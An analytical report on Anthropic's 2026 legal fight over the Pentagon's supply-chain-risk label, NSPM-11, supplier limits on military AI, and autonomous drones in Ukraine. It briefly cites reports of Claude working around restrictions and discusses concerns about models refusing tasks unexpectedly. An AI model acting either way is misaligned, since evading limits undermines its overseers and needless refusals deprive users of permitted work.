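Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and denied the company a fair process. The procurement law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin found that Anthropic didn't fit this definition. The label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, as Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. The government also weakened its own case on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, when Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

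On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled the opposite way on the other designation by two votes to one. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's argument, which relied on the timeline. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had kept giving it work. The Pentagon acted only after the company refused a contract term, so the majority concluded that the refusal, not the company's speech, was the cause. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute didn't authorise the action.

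The timeline is good evidence of why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude. It doesn't explain why a company that sells boots to the army should have to stop using Claude for its accounting, as Hegseth's order required. The appeals court reviewed a narrower measure than that order, so the two rulings conflict less than their results suggest.

The majority also worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A contract clause can't cause that, but a trained refusal could. A new version of a model might also refuse tasks the old one performed. But installed models don't change by themselves, and the Pentagon tests each version before using it, which would reveal frequent refusals but not rare ones. The same is true of any supplier's model, even one with no usage policy.

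Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

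The litigation won't settle whether suppliers should set limits, whatever its outcome. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the government could choose not to buy the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The parties disagree about what else the government may do to a company that refuses to allow certain uses.

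### What other AI companies accepted

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Companies that have signed since have presumably accepted it. The clause leaves the limits to legislators and to the Pentagon, which makes the first judgment about what is lawful. American law doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons, so the clause would allow a use that Anthropic's policy forbade.

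OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic's relationship with the department collapsed. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. His remark is weak evidence about OpenAI's terms because he runs Anthropic, a competitor that had just lost the business. A technical safety layer could in principle restrict a customer more effectively than Anthropic's contractual policy did, depending on what it blocks and who can switch it off.

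Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in a personal capacity, and so did former service secretaries and retired senior officers. A fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed one supporting the government.

### NSPM-11's rules for suppliers

In June 2026, while both lawsuits were pending, the White House issued NSPM-11, the memorandum that also ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09. It directs national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system their personnel depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

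The supplier would clearly break this rule if it kept a remote off switch or updated the harbour agent overnight without telling the navy. The two-signature rule suggested earlier for updates to the gun's monitor would prevent such an update. Usage policies are a harder case. A clause against targeting gives the supplier no technical power over the agent, but if the supplier could get a court order to enforce the clause, it might count as able to "prevent use". The memorandum never mentions "all lawful uses". Based on Lin's findings, Claude Gov may already have met the memorandum's technical requirements.

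The rule also has a safety drawback. If the supplier discovers that a new version mistakes training flights for drones, it can't switch that version off on its own. Waymo didn't need a customer's consent to restrict its own cars' freeway driving after they entered construction zones. A military contract could require the supplier to report such a fault at once, and could name an officer who can approve a shutdown at any hour.

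As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The memorandum doesn't define "pattern", so a supplier can't tell whether refusing the same term in two negotiations would count.

Agency heads may grant waivers for up to a year where they need the company, for example for urgent operations, testing or sharing intelligence about threats. They must report each waiver to two presidential advisers within 30 days, but the memorandum doesn't require anyone to tell Congress or the public. It also doesn't specify whether an agency can renew a waiver. An exception is plausibly needed, since in April 2026, weeks after the ban, White House officials were discussing collaboration with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

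### Arguments for government control

A serious objection to letting companies decide what an army may do is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. If every leading supplier refused the same use, the effect would be something like a law that nobody voted for. The objection is weaker against one company's contract terms, because the government can reject them and buy from another supplier. Elections are also a poor check on uses that the government keeps secret.

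A more practical reason is that nobody outside the chain of command should have to approve a shot. A harbour operator with 3.5 seconds to judge a fast drone doesn't have time to telephone a company in San Francisco. But a limit that both sides agree on before the system enters service doesn't add anyone to the chain. Officers can plan around a contractual limit in the same way that they plan around a missile's 20-kilometre range.

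The government's best argument is probably that it depends on its suppliers. In March the Pentagon gave its units 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. Ten days after that deadline, it was still preparing to finish moving its classified work by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A supplier that withdrew during a war could do real damage before the military replaced it, even if it couldn't alter or disable the installed models, because the military would get no new versions or repairs. But the military can reduce this risk without forcing suppliers to accept every lawful use. It can keep its own copies of the models, qualify a second supplier and require a long notice period. NSPM-11 itself calls for several vendors.

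### Arguments for supplier limits

The maker of a model has usually seen it fail in more ways than any customer has. Anthropic's reports of Claude working around restrictions, including the false murder tip, are evidence that the company had reason to be cautious about autonomous use. But Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts and doesn't know the harbour's sensors or traffic. A supplier that calls a model unreliable should therefore provide failure rates and test conditions, so that the navy can check the claim against its own trials.

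Punishing a supplier for such a claim is also risky for the military. In his memo, Michael listed Anthropic's insistence on restrictive terms among the things that raised the company's risk level. If suppliers learn that they can lose their other customers for giving a warning, some will keep quiet about weaknesses that soldiers need to know about.

A company may also object on grounds of conscience. That justifies declining to sell, just as it justifies a person's refusal to work on weapons. It is a weaker reason for controlling a customer after the sale, particularly if the company changes its mind halfway through a war. Companies' moral views also differ, so a supplier that accepts the right to forbid autonomous weapons on moral grounds would have to accept another company's right to forbid the defence of an ally.

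US liability law gives a supplier more reason to warn about a use than to forbid it. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military suppliers from many claims over defective designs if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier had warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about and the government didn't. An American supplier that discloses a weakness in writing is therefore in a better legal position than one that doesn't, whether or not it forbids the use.

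The argument from gaps in the law is strongest for surveillance. An agency might lawfully hold many separate pieces of information about each person in a city, and AI could combine them into detailed profiles. An "all lawful uses" term doesn't prevent this if the law doesn't yet prohibit it. NSPM-11's ban on "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" has the same weakness. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the civil liberties group EPIC dismisses the memorandum's promises on constitutional rights as lip service.

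A supplier's contract is a poor substitute for a statute, though. It binds only one customer of one supplier, outsiders may never see it, and the customer can switch to a more permissive vendor, as the Pentagon did. At best, it restrains some uses until Congress acts.

### Separating reliability from values

These limits can be sorted by whether the supplier would lift them if the system passed its trials. A rule against using the harbour agent in winter is about reliability, so the supplier should lift it if the agent performs well in winter trials. A rule against tracking the ferry's passengers is about values, because the tracking would be more objectionable if the software did it better.

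By this test, Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability, since Amodei said some uses were beyond what "today's technology can safely and reliably do". Its limit on surveillance was mainly about values, with a smaller worry that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended. Anthropic blurred the distinction by saying that giving up its essential limits would contradict its "deeply held values", which made it easier for the Pentagon to treat a technical warning as ideology.

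A reliability limit belongs in the use statement, with the supplier's test data attached. The navy should be able to lift it after documented trials by people outside the unit that wants the change. Before the sale, the supplier should state any limit based on values, precisely enough for the navy to decide whether to buy. "Lethal autonomous warfare" is too vague, because it may or may not cover a supervised gun that fires only at uncrewed drones.

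Even a reliability limit involves a value judgement. A supplier can measure that its model wrongly flags 1 training flight in 1,000 as hostile, but whether that is reliable enough depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed attack. Commanders make the same comparison when they set the gun's confidence threshold.

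## Do the limits cost too much, or allow too much?

Some critics object to the limits themselves. Military critics argue that constrained weapons will lose wars. Supporters of a ban argue that rules on use legitimize weapons that states should outlaw.

### The case that limits lose wars

Most drones depend on a radio link to an operator. CSIS calls this link their critical weakness, because they become useless when jamming, terrain or distance breaks it. If a person must approve every strike, an enemy can prevent strikes by jamming the link.

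People are also in short supply. According to CSIS, one small attack drone can occupy a team of three to six, so a unit of 60 can attack with 10 to 20 drones at once. Euromaidan Press reports that pilots struggle to fly more than five drones at a time, while AI could control hundreds. Defenders are short of people too. In October 2025 Russia sent about 5,300 long-range drones against Ukrainian cities, an average of 171 a day.

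Another concern is that rivals have fewer scruples. Russia learns from every attack its autonomous drones make, and CSIS warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". However, CSIS recommends that American forces experiment in their own exercises, which wouldn't require looser limits in combat.

### How autonomous the drones in Ukraine are

Most of the AI on these drones steers towards a target that a person has already chosen. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes this process on the Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone. The operator locks on to an object, and the software follows its contrast and movement, even if the link fails. The software doesn't recognise what the object is. By the Pentagon's definitions, a drone used this way is semi-autonomous. Ukraine adopted similar guidance systems on a large scale for small quadcopters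 in 2025 and for longer-range drones in 2026, according to the newsletter Trench Art.

Ukraine's Hornet is harder to classify. It can detect, track and engage targets by itself, and a defence source told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. Those figures don't show how often a person picked the target first.

CSIS judges that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in October and November 2025 had no modem or other link to an operator. CSIS also describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned mission, circled over vehicles and civilians, and attacked. That incident is weaker evidence of full autonomy because V2Us intercepted that June and July still had modems, so an operator might have directed the attack.

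On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Dominican Republic Post's *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’* (2026), a reprint from Al Jazeera, cites a New York Times analysis that called this Russia's first recorded use of a fully autonomous attack drone. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones in the attack had cameras but no antennas, and that about six flew together without transmitting. Ukrainian investigators believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where the software would choose a final target, such as propane tanks.

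CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) adds that the drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target. The deaths are therefore weak evidence of how well the software recognises targets. Somebody chose to send an explosive drone to a petrol station, and a human pilot might have killed the same people.

The drone was a Molniya, a model that CSIS had said needed an operator to choose the target. Russia apparently changed its category by removing the antenna and adding a minicomputer costing a few hundred dollars.

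Ukraine may have done something similar earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's claim that in about mid-2024 ten drones in "Terminator mode" cut their links, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them. Kyiv hasn't confirmed it. According to Meduza, a former Ukrainian defence minister has said Ukraine is testing systems that select their own targets in Crimea.

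McAuliffe (2026) concludes in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that a fully autonomous battlefield hasn't arrived, but considers hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones plausible within a few years. CSIS also holds that nobody has fielded "end-to-end" autonomy, in which a drone receives a goal and works out the route, the target and the method of attack. A drone can have much less autonomy than that and still count as an autonomous weapon system.

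### Where the gain in effectiveness comes from

The best evidence for the military critics comes from CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which reports that autonomous navigation makes drone strikes three to four times more likely to succeed. Breaking Defense (2025) gives the same ratio, but it draws on a CSIS analyst for other estimates, so the two figures may not be independent.

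This gain comes from navigation and steering, and an army can get most of it while a person still selects every target. Requiring a live link until impact would lose the gain, which is a good reason not to require one.

Letting software select targets as well might add more hits, but it would also add errors. Suppose an army launches 100 drones, jamming cuts the links to 40 of them before the operators can choose a target, and 70% of the drones that lock on hit what they lock on to. If the operators choose correctly, they get 60 × 0.7 = 42 hits. If the software chooses for all 100 drones and picks the wrong object one time in ten, there are 70 hits, of which 63 are on real targets and 7 are on something else.

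Removing the operators therefore gains 21 correct hits and adds 7 wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong hit is less than three times as bad as a missed target, which might be true if the wrong objects are burnt-out tanks, but not if they are ambulances. With an error rate of 1 in 100, the army would gain 27.3 correct hits for 0.7 wrong ones, and the break-even ratio would rise from 3 to 39. These numbers are invented, but they show that the military case for autonomous selection depends on an error rate that no army has published.

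CSIS found that narrow, robust AI consistently outperformed more ambitious designs in Russia's drone programmes. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones and 400 Lancets, a more sophisticated weapon that costs around $50,000. The basic Molniya started at about $300. The company Kronshtadt had promoted drone swarms since 2021 but has no confirmed use of one in combat. Launch counts reflect what an army can afford, though, and the Molniya is simple because it has to be cheap. The comparison shows that limited autonomy can be very useful to armies, but it doesn't show that safety rules helped them.

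### Friendly fire and lost trust

Defenders of limits reply that an unreliable weapon hits its own side, loses its commanders' trust and ends up in storage. The Patriot shootdowns led the Pentagon's advisers to ask for more operator control, and Waymo lost its access to California's freeways because of the closed-lane incidents. A drone that searches for vehicles near a front line will also detect friendly ones, and in Ukraine both armies drive many of the same Soviet-designed models.

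Some limits plainly add fighting strength, as the F-16's ground-collision software does by saving aircraft.

The drones at Zaporizhzhia show that an army can now afford to try full autonomy, but it is still doubtful that cheap hardware can run it reliably. DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reported that Ukrainian developers weren't pursuing full autonomy because they couldn't build small computers powerful enough to do it reliably.

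The argument from trust has a serious gap. An army has good reason to withdraw a weapon that kills its own soldiers, but it may keep one that kills civilians on the other side. CSIS found, for example, that Russia kept developing the V2U despite the civilian casualties it caused. Self-interest therefore supports limits against friendly fire much more strongly than limits that protect enemy civilians.

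### Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States is reorganising its forces to adopt these weapons faster. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command on 30 September 2026. Hegseth concluded from Ukraine that no single type of drone wins wars and that armed forces need a system built to adapt. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command and will link troops with companies in short development cycles.

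*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets the command's timetable. The team must consult Congress about the command's powers by 31 December, and the Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

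The command's mission in the memo covers speed, scale and cost, but not reliability or human judgment. Directive 3000.09 or its replacement would still limit the command's weapons, but short development cycles make testing harder. If a unit updates its classifier every week and proper trials take a month, troops will always be using a version that nobody has finished testing.

The Pentagon's 2027 budget request fits the same pattern. CSIS puts the request for the existing autonomous warfare group at roughly $54 billion, up from a budget of $225 million. The 2027 request would also shrink the Pentagon's independent test office.

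### The case for a ban

Supporters of a ban can accept that limits reduce errors and still object, because they believe a machine should never decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. Unlike a soldier, a weapon that matches sensor readings to a target profile can't hesitate, notice that somebody is trying to surrender, or feel responsible afterwards.

On this view, operational rules do harm because they lead officials to ask how often a machine may make a mistake instead of whether it should kill people. Once a navy has approved a threshold of 0.998, a death within the permitted error rate looks like an acceptable consequence of a system that worked as planned.

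Supporters of a ban also distrust flexible wording. Small Wars Journal opposes a total ban but concedes that the directive leaves "appropriate" judgment ambiguous, especially where jamming is heavy. It calls for the Pentagon to specify when people may be out of the loop. This would make the phrase clearer, though the Pentagon could change its meaning at any time.

Even a clear rule might exist only on paper. Russia and Ukraine both say that their battlefield software offers options and a commander decides. Marina Miron of King's College London told Al Jazeera that it is "impossible to find out" whether this is true, and that commanders short of time often do what the AI suggests. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of target interception, but AI now steers many Ukrainian drones in that stage. Either the prohibition is narrower than that summary implies,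 or some units ignore it.

### Precise weapons and absent powers

The usual reply to the moral argument is that precise weapons may spare civilians. El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026) notes that some experts consider AI weapons safer, while the Red Cross strongly opposes their use without human involvement. A drone that hits one tank is better for people nearby than an artillery barrage, but the fairer comparison is with the same drone when a person selects the target. Neither army has published civilian deaths per strike for both methods. Whether precision spares civilians also depends on the target, since a drone that could find propane tanks perfectly would be more dangerous to people at a petrol station.

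Opponents of a ban also argue that it would bind few of the states that matter. *1680. dzień wojny. Sztuczna inteligencja i roboty na polu walki* (Fiszer and Fiszer, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats together got key provisions on controlling autonomous weapons deleted at UN talks in Geneva. Small Wars Journal expects adversaries to ignore or circumvent a total ban and prefers international standards for testing and accountability, though the same adversaries could ignore those too.

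The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines offers some support to both sides. More than 160 states joined it even though the United States, Russia and China did not, so a ban can evidently spread without the major powers. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because of the threat from Russia, which suggests a ban may not hold when a dangerous neighbour never joined it.

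A narrower ban would avoid part of the dispute. If states outlawed only weapons that select people as targets, as the ICRC proposes, the harbour gun could continue to shoot down uncrewed drones. Weapons that select vehicles would be the hard cases, because most vehicles have people inside.

### What an inspector could check

Suppose two rival navies agree that their harbour guns will fire without an operator's approval only at small drones, and each lets the other send an inspector.

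| Evidence | What the inspector could establish | How the navy could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Declared limits | What the navy has promised | Keep the real settings different from the declared ones |
| Logs | Whether the recorded shots obeyed the limits | Switch off the recorder or withhold the file |
| Test records | How a named software version performed | Test under easy conditions, or field another version |
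| Installed software | Whether the program matches the declared one | Load a different program after the visit |
| Hardware interlocks | Whether the gun can turn towards the town, or fire without a key | Rebuild the gun |

An inspector could check the installed software by comparing its digest with that of the declared version. The inspector would have to read the memory directly, because altered software could report the declared version's digest. In a large fleet, checking a random sample would work. If a navy had secretly altered the software on 1% of 10,000 drones, an inspector who examined 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered drone, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

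The result would be valid only on the day of the visit. At the harbour, one software update could change the list of targets, the confidence threshold, the edge of the firing zone and the four-hour limit overnight, but it couldn't remove a steel stop or bypass a key switch wired into the firing circuit. Hardware changes take longer. If a technician needed half an hour to rewire each drone, 100 technicians would need about six working days to convert 10,000. The other navy might notice in time to respond, although a state that builds new drones in small workshops could hide the work.

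An inspector can more easily tell from a drone's hardware that no person was in control than that one was. A drone with no antenna, modem or cable can't receive an operator's veto. A drone with an antenna might have an operator, or it might have a mode that cuts the link after launch, as in the "Terminator" claim. An inspector examining a drone with that mode on the ground would find nothing wrong with its radio.

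Experts can sometimes inspect a weapon's software from its wreckage, a check that no treaty provides for. The minicomputer that Ukraine recovered at Zaporizhzhia wasn't encrypted, so experts could view its stored terrain images and identify from its code the kinds of target it had been trained to attack. Russia could prevent such inspections by encrypting future ones. Small Wars Journal points out that drones without a data link may leave few operator logs or video feeds, which makes violations easier to deny.

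Controlling the parts can't replace inspection. Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that the Nvidia minicomputer isn't sold in Russia but is available through resale markets.

No navy will show everything, because the full use statement would reveal when the gun holds fire. Allies might accept that risk with each other, but rivals probably wouldn't. Rivals could still share less sensitive evidence, such as log digests left with a neutral body, or let each other examine the interlocks without seeing the targeting software.

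Poor verification, often used as an argument against limits, is almost as much of a problem for a ban. An inspector who can't tell whether software obeys a four-hour limit also can't tell whether it will select its own targets tomorrow. A ban does have the advantage that a single proven case of autonomous target selection would be a breach, without any argument about hours or thresholds.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

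Several of these disputes are about facts. Armies could measure how many extra hits autonomous selection produces under jamming, how often it picks the wrong object, and whether it kills more or fewer civilians than operators do with the same drone. It is also a factual question whether a treaty would restrain states that refuse to sign it, but nobody can test that in advance.

How to weigh a wrong hit against a missed target is a value judgement, and so is how much danger an army should accept for its own soldiers to protect civilians on the other side. Whether a machine may decide to kill a person at all is also a moral question.

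People often argue about the moral question as if it were factual. A supporter of a ban may cite the deaths at Zaporizhzhia, and an opponent may cite better hit rates, even though neither would change position if the evidence favored the other side. Ukraine and Russia could settle some of the factual questions from their own strike records, but both have military reasons to keep those records secret.
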